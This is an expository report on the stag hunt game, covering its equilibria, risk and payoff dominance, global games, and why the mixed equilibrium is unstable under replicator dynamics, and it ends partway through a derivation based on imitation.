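# Stag hunt games, risk dominance and the instability of mixed equilibria under replicator dynamics

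## The stag hunt and its three equilibria

A stag hunt is a two-player game in which both players do best by taking a risky action together, but each can choose a safer action with a lower payoff. Economists, biologists and philosophers use it to study cooperation that would benefit everyone but may not happen. In *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020) cite bank runs, currency attacks and technologies that need a minimum number of users as cases where people face this kind of uncertainty about what others will do.

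The game has three equilibria, which are combinations of behaviour that neither player could improve on by changing alone. Both players can take the risk, both can play safe, or both can randomise in one particular proportion. Much of the theory is about which of these a pair of players, or a whole population, arrives at. In the standard model of evolution in a large population, the randomised equilibrium is a tipping point, and a population on either side of it moves away, towards all-risky or all-safe.

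### From Rousseau's sentence to a payoff table

The name comes from a passage in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's 1755 discourse on inequality, in which early humans hunt a deer. Everyone can see that the hunt will succeed only if each man stays at his post, but when a hare runs past one of them, he chases it without caring that his companions will lose their deer. Rousseau was writing about foresight, and the people he describes "hardly thought of the morrow", in the English version at SparkNotes, *The Second Part*.

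Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, an address to the American Philosophical Association, lists some details that Rousseau leaves out, such as what a hare is worth compared with a share of the deer and how likely the hunt is to succeed if everyone stays put. Osborne (2004), in the textbook chapter *Nash Equilibrium*, presents the modern game as one interpretation of Rousseau's sentence. This interpretation assumes that each hunter prefers a share of the stag to a hare. If a hunter preferred the hare whatever the others did, the game would not be a stag hunt.

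With two hunters and two actions there are four possible payoffs for a player, and four letters to name them.

| | The other hunts stag | The other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Player hunts stag | R = 5 | S = 0 |
| Player hunts hare | T = 4 | P = 2 |

The letters come from the literature on the prisoner's dilemma. *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics* (Luthi, Tomassini and Pestelacci, 2009) defines R as the reward for cooperating together, S as the sucker's payoff, T as the temptation to defect and P as the punishment when both defect. These names fit the stag hunt loosely, since the temptation T pays less than the reward R.

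In this report's running game, two stag hunters get 5 each (R = 5), and a lone stag hunter gets nothing (S = 0). A hare hunter gets 4 if the other hunts stag (T = 4), because he has all the hares to himself. Two hare hunters get 2 each (P = 2), because they get in each other's way. The easy game, used for contrast, keeps R = 5 and S = 0 but lowers the hare payoffs to T = 2 and P = 1, which makes the case for stag much stronger.

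### What makes it a stag hunt

Three inequalities define the game.

- R > T: if the other hunts stag, it pays to join in.
- P > S: if the other hunts hare, it pays to hunt hare too.
- R > P: both players are better off with stag than with hare.

The analysis below depends mainly on two deviation losses, R − T and P − S. A player loses R − T by switching to hare when the other hunts stag, and P − S by switching to stag when the other hunts hare. These losses are 1 and 2 in the running game, and 3 and 1 in the easy game.

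Dal Bó and colleagues require exactly these three inequalities. Other authors require more, so the same name covers slightly different games. One difference is whether T can equal P. Skyrms first makes a hare worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, so that T = P, and then includes cases where the hare hunter does a little better without competition, so that T > P. Osborne's main example also has T = P. He uses R = 3, S = 0, T = 2, P = 1 for a variant that models two countries deciding whether to arm, while Szabó and Fáth's review *Evolutionary games on graphs* gives the same four numbers for the stag hunt itself. A biological paper, *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, requires T > P because it treats the stag hunt as one of a family of social dilemmas in which players prefer a cooperating partner whether or not they cooperate themselves.

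The most permissive of the philosophical sources is the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, which places both T and P between R and S and leaves their order open. T < P makes sense if hare hunters help each other, T > P if they compete. (The entry attaches these two explanations the wrong way round.)

Some definitions of the stag hunt also require hare to be risk dominant, meaning that it is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose stag or hare. This holds whenever T + P > R + S. *Constructing quantum games from non-factorizable joint probabilities* (2007) requires this inequality, along with T ≥ P, before a game counts as a stag hunt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "stag hunt" in the wider sense and calls the games that meet the extra condition stag hunt dilemmas.

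The running game passes all of these tests, since 4 > 2 and 4 + 2 > 5 + 0. The easy game fails the last one, because 2 + 1 < 5. The wide usage is more useful because the three inequalities are enough to produce the three equilibria, and we can then check whether hare is risk dominant in a particular game. The narrow usage requires this by definition.

### The two pure equilibria

A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices in which each is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by changing alone.

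Osborne separates two ideas in this definition, that each player chooses the best action given a belief about the other and that this belief is correct. To explain where correct beliefs could come from, he suggests imagining a large population from which players are drawn at random for each game. Players never get to know a particular opponent, but they learn from experience what opponents typically do. An equilibrium is then a steady state of this population. The definition does not explain how the population reaches that state.

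The running game has two equilibria in which nobody randomises, stag-stag and hare-hare. If both hunt stag, each gets 5 and would get 4 by switching. If both hunt hare, each gets 2 and would get 0 by switching. The two mismatched cells are not equilibria, because the stag hunter gets 0 and would get 2 by switching to hare. By the same reasoning, any game with R > T and P > S has these two equilibria.

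So far, only the order of the payoffs has mattered. Osborne's chapter treats payoffs purely as a ranking, so 3, 2, 1 and 100, 0, −2 carry the same information. The sizes of the payoffs matter once players randomise, because a player facing an uncertain opponent has to weigh payoffs against probabilities. The running game and the easy game rank the four outcomes identically, but their third equilibria are far apart.

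### The mixed equilibrium

A mixed strategy is a rule for choosing at random, such as "hunt stag with probability one half". Suppose the other player hunts stag with probability x. In the running example, hunting stag gives a payoff of 5 with probability x and 0 otherwise, so its expected payoff is 5x. The expected payoff from hunting hare is 4x + 2(1 − x) = 2 + 2x.

A player will randomise only if both actions have the same average payoff, since otherwise it would be better to take the same action every time. Setting the two averages equal gives 5x = 2 + 2x, so x = 2/3. If both players hunt stag with probability 2/3, each is indifferent between the two actions and neither can gain by changing, so this pair of strategies is the game's mixed Nash equilibrium.

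The same step with letters gives the general formula. Indifference requires

$$xR + (1-x)S = xT + (1-x)P .$$

Collecting the terms in x on one side and those in 1 − x on the other turns this into

$$x(R-T) = (1-x)(P-S) .$$

On the left is the advantage of stag over hare when the other hunts stag, weighted by how often that happens. On the right is the advantage of hare when the other hunts hare, weighted in the same way. Solving for x:

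$$x^* = \frac{P-S}{R-S-T+P} .$$

The denominator is the sum of the two deviation losses, so x* is the hare equilibrium's share of that sum. It is 2/(1 + 2) = 2/3 in the running game and 1/(3 + 1) = 1/4 in the easy game.

There is no fourth equilibrium in which one player randomises and the other doesn't. Stag is strictly better against an opponent who always hunts stag, and hare is strictly better against one who always hunts hare, so a player has no reason to randomise against either. If both randomise, each must make the other indifferent, so both must play x*.

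The mixed equilibrium does not require individuals to randomise. It can also describe a well-mixed population, which *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation* (2013) describes as one where every individual meets any other with equal probability. If two thirds of the population always hunt stag and one third always hunt hare, a player faces the same odds as against a single opponent who randomises, and does equally well with either action. x* is then the stag threshold, the share of stag hunters at which both actions pay the same. In the running game, stag pays 3.5 and hare 3.4 when 70 per cent hunt stag, while stag pays 3.0 and hare 3.2 when 60 per cent do. Stag is therefore the better action above the threshold and hare the better action below it, which makes the mixed equilibrium unstable under replicator dynamics.

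### A bigger stag, less stag hunting

If the reward for a successful stag hunt rises from 5 to 6 and the other payoffs in the running game stay the same, the probability of stag in the mixed equilibrium falls from 2/3 to 2/(2 + 2) = 1/2. At R = 8 it is 1/3. Improving the safe outcome has the opposite effect. If R stays at 5 and two hare hunters get 3 each instead of 2, the probability of stag rises from 2/3 to 3/4.

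A higher payoff for stag lowers the probability of hunting stag in the mixed equilibrium, which would be backwards as a forecast of how people respond to rewards. Each player's equilibrium probability is the one that leaves the other player indifferent between stag and hare, not one chosen to improve that player's own payoff. When the payoff for stag rises, stag becomes worth trying with a less reliable partner, so the probability that leaves the other player indifferent falls.

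As a threshold, x* moves in the sensible direction, since a bigger stag means that fewer stag hunters have to be around before joining them is worthwhile. Dal Bó and colleagues interpret the mixed equilibrium in roughly this way. They treat its probability of hare, 1 − x*, as the highest probability of meeting a hare hunter at which stag is still a best response. That probability rises with R.

### Low payoff is no reason to reject it

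Luthi and colleagues remark that the mixed equilibrium "is commonly dismissed because of its inefficiency". It is inefficient. In the running game it pays each player 5 × 2/3 = 10/3, against 5 for two stag hunters, because the players fail to match in four meetings out of nine. But hare-hare pays only 2 and nobody dismisses it as an equilibrium, so a low payoff cannot justify dismissing the mixed equilibrium while keeping hare-hare.

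Whether the mixed equilibrium pays more than hare-hare turns on the order of T and P, the same point on which the definitions disagree. At the mixed equilibrium both actions pay the same, so it is enough to work out what hare earns there:

$$P + x^*(T-P) .$$

The expected payoff in the mixed equilibrium exceeds P exactly when T > P. In Skyrms's original version, with R = 4, S = 0 and T = P = 3, each player in that equilibrium hunts stag with probability 3/4 and has an expected payoff of 3, the same as a hare hunter always gets.

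The payoff ranking of the mixed equilibrium and hare-hare can be reversed without changing either player's incentives. Subtracting 2.5 from each payoff a player gets when the other hunts stag gives R = 2.5 and T = 1.5, with S = 0 and P = 2 unchanged. This gives a player no reason to act differently, because the loss depends only on the other's choice. The deviation losses are still 1 and 2, and the mixed equilibrium still has stag with probability 2/3, but its payoff is now 5/3, which is less than the 2 from hare-hare. If the mixed equilibrium were judged by its payoff, it would be accepted in one of these games and rejected in the other, although a player's best response to any given opponent is the same in both. The sound objection is that it is unstable, which depends only on the deviation losses.

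Raising R lowers x*, and when T > P this also lowers everyone's payoff at the mixed equilibrium. At R = 6, for example, the payoff is 3, down from 10/3.

### Neighbouring games

The signs of R − T and P − S distinguish the stag hunt from most other well-known two-player, two-action games. In the table, "stag" means the cooperative action in each game.

| Game | R − T | P − S | Example (R, S, T, P) | Equilibria |
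|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | + | + | 5, 0, 4, 2 | both stag; both hare; mixed, with stag 2/3 |
| Pure coordination | + | + | 1, 0, 0, 1 | both stag; both hare; mixed, with stag 1/2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | − | + | 3, 1, 4, 2 | both hare |
| Hawk-dove | − | − | 3, 2, 4, 1 | one stag and one hare, either way round; mixed, with stag 1/2 |

In a game of pure coordination, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on, the players care only about matching. It has the same signs as the stag hunt, but in the stag hunt R > P, so both players prefer the equilibrium where they both hunt stag. The remaining combination, plus and minus, is the harmony game, where stag is the better action whatever the other player does.

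*Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, a paper on cooperation between organisations, uses "greed" for T − R, the gain from exploiting a cooperative partner, and "fear" for P − S, the loss from cooperating alone. In the paper, both terms refer to payoffs, not feelings. A prisoner's dilemma contains both, but a stag hunt contains only fear because nobody gains by exploiting a cooperative partner. The only reason to hunt hare is doubt that the other player will hunt stag.

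A mixed equilibrium exists only when the two differences have the same sign, because only then does the formula for x* give a number strictly between 0 and 1. Traulsen and Hauert's review *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) gives a matching condition for a population to have a rest point with both actions present. Hawk-dove also meets the condition, with both differences negative, but there the population moves towards the mixture instead of away from it. Luthi and colleagues say the stag hunt is also called Snowdrift or Chicken, but these are the usual names for hawk-dove. The common alternative name for the stag hunt is "assurance game".

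Repeating a prisoner's dilemma can turn it into a stag hunt. Skyrms starts from the prisoner's dilemma in the table and supposes that after each round the same two players play again with probability 0.6, which gives an average of 2.5 rounds. He allows them two strategies. One always defects. The other, called Trigger, cooperates until the partner defects and then always defects. Two Trigger players get 3 per round, for an expected total of 7.5 each. A defector who meets a Trigger player gets 4 in the first round and 2 in each later round, for an expected total of 7. The Trigger player in that match expects 4, and two defectors expect 5 each.

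So the repeated game has R = 7.5, S = 4, T = 7 and P = 5, which is a stag hunt. Its deviation losses, 0.5 and 1, are half those of the running game, so its mixed equilibrium has the same probability of cooperation, 2/3. If the probability of another round falls below one half, the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

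## Payoff dominance and risk dominance

Stag-stag and hare-hare are both equilibria of the running game, so the definition of equilibrium does not determine which one a hunter should prepare for. In their 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten tried to find a single solution for every game. They compared equilibria by payoff and by risk. In the running game, stag-stag has the higher payoff, but hare is the better choice for a player who has no idea what the other will do.

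### The definitions

One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it gives every player a higher payoff. Stag-stag payoff-dominates hare-hare in every stag hunt, because the game's definition requires R > P. The payoffs are 5 and 2 in the running game, and 5 and 1 in the easy game.

Risk dominance compares the deviation losses, which are R − T at stag-stag and P − S at hare-hare. The equilibrium with the larger product of the two players' losses risk dominates the other. In the running game the products are 1 × 1 = 1 at stag-stag and 2 × 2 = 4 at hare-hare, so hare-hare is risk dominant.

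In *Strategic Equilibrium*, van Damme (2002) describes the intuition behind risk dominance in terms of players who know that the solution is one of two equilibria but not which one. If they eventually conclude that stag-stag is too risky, hare-hare risk dominates it.

Symmetric games with two actions have two quicker tests for risk dominance. The first compares the actions' expected payoffs against an opponent who is equally likely to choose either. In the running game, the expected payoff is (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5 for stag and (4 + 2)/2 = 3 for hare, so hare is risk dominant. Under the second test, hare is risk dominant if the stag threshold x* is above 1/2, and here it is 2/3.

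The three tests are equivalent. Both deviation losses are positive, so hare has the larger product of deviation losses exactly when P − S > R − T. Rearranging gives P + T > R + S, and dividing by 2 shows that hare earns more than stag on average against an opponent who plays each with probability 1/2. Since x* is P − S divided by the sum of the two losses, it exceeds 1/2 under the same condition.

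| | Running game: stag | Running game: hare | Easy game: stag | Easy game: hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff if both choose it | 5 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Product of deviation losses | 1 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Payoff against a 50-50 opponent | 2.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| How likely a matching partner must be | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

In the easy game, stag is both payoff dominant and risk dominant. In the running game, raising R from 5 to 6 would make neither equilibrium risk dominant, and any higher R would make stag dominant by both criteria.

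### Why the losses are multiplied

The reason for multiplying the hunters' losses instead of adding them becomes clear when their payoffs differ. Suppose Ann loses 1 by leaving stag-stag and 4 by leaving hare-hare, while Bob loses 3 and 1. The products are 3 for stag-stag and 4 for hare-hare, and the sums, 4 and 5, give the same ranking. If Bob's payoffs are written in units a tenth of the size, his losses become 30 and 10. Neither hunter has any reason to act differently, but the sums are now 31 and 14, which reverses their ranking. The products are 30 and 40, so their ranking stays the same.

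An equivalent test uses thresholds. Ann will hunt stag only if Bob does so with probability at least 4/5, and Bob will hunt stag only if Ann does so with probability at least 1/4. Van Damme shows that stag-stag is risk dominant exactly when the two thresholds add up to less than 1. Here they add up to 1.05, so stag-stag is not risk dominant.

Harsanyi and Selten also proved that, for games with two players, two actions and two strict equilibria (ones where a player who deviates alone is strictly worse off), only this rule meets four requirements:

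- Either one equilibrium dominates the other or they tie.
- They tie if the game is symmetric and the players prefer different equilibria.
- Two games with the same best replies have the same ranking.
- If an equilibrium is ahead or level and becomes more attractive to one player, it is then strictly ahead.

Payoff dominance violates the requirement that the choice between equilibria depend only on best replies. Subtracting the same amount from R and T leaves the mixed equilibrium and every best reply unchanged, but it can change which equilibrium is payoff dominant. In the running game, subtracting 3.5 reduces the stag-stag payoff to 1.5 while hare-hare still pays 2, so hare-hare becomes payoff dominant. One therefore cannot hold both that the choice should depend only on the players' incentives and that a large joint reward is itself a reason to expect stag.

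### Maximin and risk aversion

Risk dominance is easy to confuse with caution. The most cautious rule, maximin, selects the action whose worst outcome is least bad. In the running game, the worst outcome is 0 for stag and 2 for hare, so a maximin player hunts hare. In the easy game, the worst outcomes are 0 and 1, so he hunts hare again, although hare is risk dominant only in the running game. The maximin choice does not depend on R. If R in the easy game were 1,000, he would still hunt hare, even though stag would have the higher expected payoff whenever the chance that the other player hunts stag exceeded one in 999.

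Risk dominance is distinct from risk aversion, which describes how a person turns outcomes into utilities, for example by valuing a sure £50 above an even chance of £100. The payoffs in a game table are already utilities, so they include any risk aversion. Risk dominance concerns uncertainty about what the other player will do. Hare is risk dominant in the running game even if both hunters are risk neutral.

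Risk aversion can still change which equilibrium is risk dominant, because it changes the utilities in the payoff table. Suppose the numbers in the easy game are amounts of money and each hunter's utility is the square root of what he receives. Then R is about 2.24, T is 1.41, P is 1 and S is 0. The deviation losses are 0.82 at stag and 1 at hare, and x* rises from 1/4 to about 0.55, so hare is risk dominant for these hunters.

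### p-dominance

Risk dominance is a yes-or-no property, but the last row of the table above gives more detail. *p-Dominance and Belief Potential* (Morris, Rob and Shin, 1995) introduced a graded version. An equilibrium is p-dominant if each player's equilibrium action is a best reply whenever that player assigns probability at least p to the others playing theirs. In the running game, stag-stag is p-dominant for every p from 2/3 upwards, and hare-hare for every p from 1/3 upwards. In the easy game, the thresholds are 1/4 for stag-stag and 3/4 for hare-hare.

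A lower p means the equilibrium can withstand more doubt. In a symmetric game with two players and two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one that is p-dominant for some p below 1/2. The definition of p-dominance also covers games with many actions. Lecture slides at MIT OpenCourseWare give the most general form, in which each player can have a different p.

### The argument for payoff dominance

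The argument for expecting stag-stag assumes that both hunters know the payoffs and know each other to be rational. Both prefer stag-stag to hare-hare, so if they could talk, they would agree on it at once. Since both can foresee this agreement, they can act on it without talking. Thomas Schelling called this kind of reasoning tacit bargaining.

Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, object that selecting stag-stag because both players prefer it comes close to assuming that they reason as a group. A single hunter needs grounds for believing that the other will hunt stag, and their shared preference doesn't provide them unless the other hunter is already confident that he will hunt stag too. They illustrate this with a bet in which you win $10,000 if another person accepts a similar bet and lose $90,000 if that person declines. The best outcome is for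 both to accept, but accepting makes sense only if you are at least 90 per cent sure that the other person will. They think many people would hesitate even after talking to the other player.

Harsanyi and Selten nevertheless ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance, so their theory selects stag-stag in the running example. In the postscript to their book, they conceded that players cannot generally be expected to reach the better equilibrium unless "payoff dominance is part of the rationality concept they are using". Payoff dominance is then an assumption about rationality rather than a consequence of each player's own interests.

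### What a promise is worth

They conceded this in response to an argument that Robert Aumann published as *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). Aumann disputes the step that seems safest, that hunters who could talk would settle on hunting stag.

Suppose the two hunters can exchange messages before they choose, and the messages neither bind them nor affect their payoffs. In the running game, a hunter who intends to hunt stag wants the other to hunt stag, because he then gets 5 instead of 0. A hunter who intends to hunt hare also wants the other to hunt stag, because he then gets 4 instead of 2. Each hunter will therefore promise to hunt stag whatever he intends. The other knows this, so he learns nothing from the promise. Their beliefs don't change, and if they would have hunted hare without talking, they still will.

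Aumann's argument requires T > P. If T = P, as in Skyrms's original version, a hare hunter does not care what the other does and has no motive to mislead him. If T < P, a hare hunter prefers that the other hunt hare too, so he would rather tell the truth. Aumann's example has R = 9, S = 0, T = 8 and P = 7, so hare is risk dominant, and stag is the better choice only if a hunter is more than 7/8 sure that his partner will hunt stag. But the argument does not depend on risk dominance. The easy game also has T > P, and a promise to hunt stag is just as uninformative there, although stag is the better choice for a hunter with no information about his partner. The argument removes one reason to expect stag-stag but gives no reason to expect hare-hare.

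Charness (1998), in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, sets out the economist Joseph Farrell's objection, the main one to Aumann's argument. Aumann's argument assumes that the speaker has already decided what to do. If the speaker instead promises to hunt stag before choosing, and expects the other player to believe him, he has a reason to keep his promise, because stag yields 5 against a stag hunter and hare only 4. In Charness's experiments, players who received a stag message hunted stag 94 per cent of the time when the sender wrote the message before choosing, and about half the time when the sender had already chosen. Clark, Kay and Sefton (2001), in *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?*, found that agreements were fragile in games with this payoff structure, as Aumann expected.

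Charness quotes a 1993 statement in which Harsanyi says Aumann's arguments persuaded him to drop payoff dominance and choose between equilibria by risk dominance alone. Harsanyi (1995), in *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*, then proposed a different method. The method measures how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, uses these measures to estimate a theoretical probability that each equilibrium will emerge, and selects the equilibrium with the highest probability.

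### Where a 50-50 belief could come from

The argument for risk dominance also has a weak premise, that a hunter should treat the other as equally likely to hunt stag or hare. It is not obvious why he should, since he knows the other's payoffs and could reason about them.

Harsanyi and Selten derived each hunter's forecast from a hypothetical line of thought instead of assuming those odds. Each hunter has some degree of belief that stag-stag is the solution, and hunts stag if that belief is above his threshold, which is 2/3 in the running game. An outside observer does not know the hunter's belief, regards every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and so predicts stag with probability 1/3. If the hunters adopt this forecast of each other, stag pays about 1.67 and hare about 2.67, so both hunt hare. In the easy game the forecast is 3/4, the threshold is 1/4 and both hunt stag. For games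 where these first replies do not form an equilibrium, Harsanyi and Selten add the tracing procedure, which gradually adjusts the players' plans and expectations until they do.

Van Damme and Carlsson consider this somewhat ad hoc, because the uniform distribution is an assumption about how people think. In another paper, *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993), they derive risk dominance without that assumption. In a global game, chance determines the payoffs and each player sees them with a small private error. The example below comes from van Damme, with 1 added to R and T so that it includes the running game.

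Suppose the quality of the hare hunting, h, varies from one occasion to the next. Stag pays 5 or 0 as before. Hare pays h if the other hunts hare and h + 2 if the other hunts stag, so h = 2 gives the running example. Whatever the other hunter does, stag is better if h is below 0 and hare is better if h is above 3. Between those values the game is a stag hunt with x* = h/3. Both hunters know that h is uniformly distributed between −1 and 4, and each makes his own estimate of it, which is wrong by at most 0.1.

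1. A hunter whose estimate is above 3 hunts hare, whatever he expects from the other.
2. Suppose his estimate is exactly 3. The other hunter's estimate is as likely to be above 3 as below it, so the other hunts hare with probability at least 1/2. At even odds stag pays 2.5 and hare pays 4, and at worse odds stag does even less well by comparison. So he hunts hare.
3. Hare is still better at estimates slightly below 3. If the errors are uniform, it is better down to about 2.86. Both hunters can work this out, so each now knows that the other hunts hare at any estimate above 2.86.
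4. The same reasoning applies at 2.86 and lowers the boundary again. It stops only where even odds leave a hunter indifferent, which is where 2.5 = h + 1, or h = 1.5.
5. Below 0 the argument runs the other way. A hunter with a negative estimate hunts stag, which makes stag the better choice at slightly higher estimates, and so on up to 1.5.

The only plan that survives is to hunt stag if the estimate is below 1.5 and hare if it is above. The two deviation losses are equal at h = 1.5, so the hunters choose the risk-dominant action on either side of this boundary, and they hunt hare when h = 2. The boundary stays at 1.5 however large or small the error in the estimates is.

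This result is strange because at h = 2 both hunters can be almost certain that they are in a stag hunt where cooperation pays 5. But this is not common knowledge, which would require each to know it, know that the other knows it, and so on without end. A hunter who estimates h at 2 realises that the other's estimate might be as high as 2.2, and that a hunter with an estimate of 2.2 must allow for one of 2.4. Six such steps lead past 3, where hunting hare is better whatever the other hunter does.

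The hunters can reach the same decision without all this reasoning. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, point out that a player need only treat the other as equally likely to choose either action and pick the better reply. This belief is accurate only for a hunter whose estimate is at the boundary, but it leads to the correct action for every estimate. The hunters give up the stag at 1.5, which is inefficient because stag-stag is still an equilibrium, and the better one, up to 3.

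### When private doubt does not select hare

The chain of reasoning must start from estimates of h, some low and some high, that settle a hunter's choice regardless of what anyone else does. If everyone knew that h was between 0.5 and 2.5, no hunter would have such an estimate, and both equilibria would remain.

The errors must also be about something the hunters share. Van Damme and Carlsson compare a version closer to Rousseau's story, in which each hunter has an independent chance of coming across an unusually good hare. A stag is worth 1 to each hunter if both stay at their posts. If the chance of a tempting hare is 5 per cent, there is an equilibrium in which hunters who see nothing special hunt stag, as long as an ordinary hare is worth no more than 0.95. There is also an equilibrium in which everyone always hunts hare. Independent temptations do not start the chain of reasoning, because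 a hunter learns nothing about the other's situation from his own.

Public information can also restore both equilibria. Morris and Shin study a game in which two players decide whether to invest. Investing pays θ if the other invests and θ − 1 if not, and staying out pays 0. Everyone sees a public forecast of θ with standard error τ, and each player has a private estimate with standard error σ. There is a single equilibrium, whatever the forecast, if

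$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^4}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2+\tau^2}{\sigma^2+2\tau^2}\le 2\pi .$$

If both standard errors are 0.1, the left side is about 67, far above 2π ≈ 6.3, and some forecasts allow several equilibria. If the private estimates' standard error is 0.01 instead, the left side drops to about 0.5 and there is only one equilibrium. A precise public forecast gives the players something to coordinate on, because each knows that the other has seen it.

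Morris and Shin also consider letting the players announce their private estimates. The efficient outcome is then possible if a player who stays out does not gain when the other invests. If he does gain (the condition T > P in Aumann's argument), honest announcements break down, because he wants the other to invest whatever he plans to do himself.

The rules that give the same answer for two hunters give different answers for larger groups. Suppose a stag is worth 1 to each hunter, but only if the whole group hunts it, and a hare is always worth some amount between 0 and 1. The table shows the hare value above which each rule selects hare, calculated from van Damme and Carlsson's formulas.

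| Rule | 2 hunters | 3 hunters | 10 hunters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger product of deviation losses, treating the others as one player (Güth) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Harsanyi and Selten's full definition of risk dominance | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Best reply when each of the others randomises 50-50 (Güth and Kalkofen) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.002 |
| Global game | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.1 |

The rules differ because they make different assumptions about how much the other hunters act alike. This question does not arise with only one other hunter, which is why risk dominance is unambiguous in the two-player game. In that game, the risk-dominant equilibrium also has the larger basin of attraction, the set of starting states from which a population ends up at that equilibrium. In games with more actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium may not have the largest basin.

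### Hunters who can inspect and call off the hunt

Global games and Aumann's argument both assume that a hunter who chooses stag cannot reverse the choice. Kuhle (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting*, drops that assumption and reaches the opposite conclusion to global games.

In Kuhle's model, each hunter first prepares for stag or hare. Each then gets a signal about what the other has prepared, which is correct with probability p, and decides whether to go ahead or ask for a revision. The hunt takes place only if both choose to go ahead. Otherwise they prepare again, and the delay multiplies all payoffs by δ, which is slightly below 1. Kuhle assumes R > T > P > S > 0. The running game has S = 0, on the edge of this range, so the rest of this discussion uses S = 0.1, which leaves hare risk dominant.

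If both hunters always prepare for hare, a hunter who scouts will never find a stag hunter, so hare-hare remains an equilibrium. Scouting can destabilise it only if there are trembles, small mistakes that occasionally lead a hunter to prepare for stag. Suppose this happens 5 per cent of the time, and p and δ are both 0.99. A hunter who prepares for hare every time expects 2.1. If he instead prepares for stag every time and goes ahead only when his signal indicates that the other has done the same, he waits about 17 rounds on average, but his expected payoff after discounting is about 3.6. Hare-hare is therefore no longer stable. If p and δ were 0.9, the same plan would have an expected payoff of only about 1.0, and he would stick to hare.

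Being able to call off the hunt removes most of the danger of preparing for stag. In the ordinary game a lone stag hunter gets S, and the loss P − S makes hare risk dominant. Here a mismatch usually only delays him. As p and δ approach 1, even a tiny chance of meeting a willing stag hunter is enough to make stag worthwhile. Kuhle proves that, for trembles of any fixed size, the probability that play ends in stag-stag approaches 1 in every equilibrium. Some earlier models reach the same outcome by letting a player commit to cooperation so that the other can safely follow, but Kuhle's model does not allow commitment.

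The theorem describes a limit, and getting near it can require very good scouting. With trembles of 5 per cent, the proof guarantees stag-stag at least 81 per cent of the time if p and δ are both 0.999. If both are 0.99, the guaranteed minimum falls below zero and is uninformative, although stag-stag may still be common.

The result also depends on each hunter's power to refuse. If a hunter can force the hunt to go ahead at no cost, all three equilibria of the ordinary game come back, however good the scouting is, as long as trembles are rarer than x*. The result holds again if forcing costs more than T, the most a hare hunter can earn. If the forcing cost is small but positive, hare-hare can survive. Kuhle gives an example with R = 4, T = 3, P = 2.9, S = 0.1 and a forcing cost of 0.01, in which a hare hunter who sees signs of stag gear forces the hunt at once to collect T before the other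 can back out.

The result also assumes that trembles are random in each round, so a mistake reveals nothing about what the hunter will do next. Kuhle leaves open what happens if some players are persistently inclined towards stag and others can learn who they are. He also mentions crowds waiting for a bank to open as an example of preparations that others can see. But the result depends on the power to refuse, and a depositor who notices the crowd cannot stop it from withdrawing its money.

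## Why the mixed equilibrium is unstable in one population

The arguments for payoff dominance and risk dominance concern hunters who reason about each other. Evolutionary game theory instead models a large population in which successful behaviour becomes more common. This can happen because hunters inherit their behaviour from a parent or because they copy someone who is doing better. Under suitable assumptions, both processes lead to the same equation for the share of stag hunters, and the mixed equilibrium of a stag hunt is unstable under that equation.

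### Reproduction

Taylor and Jonker introduced the replicator equation to game theory in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics* (1978). Biologists already had a definition of a stable strategy, but Taylor and Jonker knew of no systematic account of how a population moves when it is away from one.

They assume that each individual uses one action all its life and that its offspring use the same action. An individual's payoff is the rate at which it reproduces. Let x be the share of stag hunters in a well-mixed population. The expected payoffs of the two actions are then

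$$u_S = xR + (1-x)S , \qquad u_H = xT + (1-x)P .$$

The number of stag hunters grows at the rate u_S and the number of hare hunters at the rate u_H. The whole population grows at the average of the two, ū = x u_S + (1 − x) u_H. The share of stag hunters rises only if their number grows faster than the total, so its rate of change, written x′, is

$$x' = x\,(u_S - \bar u) .$$

This is the replicator equation. With two actions, u_S − ū equals (1 − x)(u_S − u_H), so the equation becomes

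$$x' = x(1-x)(u_S - u_H) .$$

If 700 of 1,000 hunters in the running game hunt stag, the payoff is 3.5 for stag and 3.4 for hare. After a hundredth of a unit of time, there are about 724.5 stag hunters and 310.2 hare hunters. Both groups have grown, but the stag hunters' share has risen from 70 per cent to 70.02 per cent. This matches the replicator equation, which gives a rate of 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.021 per unit of time, or about 0.02 percentage points in a hundredth of a unit.

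Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) point out in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* that the same equation had appeared earlier in population genetics and in work on chemical networks. The name "replicator" dates from 1983.

### Imitation

People copy each other's way of hunting and do not usually inherit it. *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (Fontanari, 2024) derives the equation from copying.

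Every hunter plays one game against a random opponent. One hunter then compares his payoff with that of another hunter chosen at random. If the other earned more, he copies the other's action with a probability equal to the difference in their payoffs divided by the largest possible difference. Otherwise he keeps his own action. In the running game the largest difference is 4, between a hare hunter who gets 4 and a stag hunter who gets 0.

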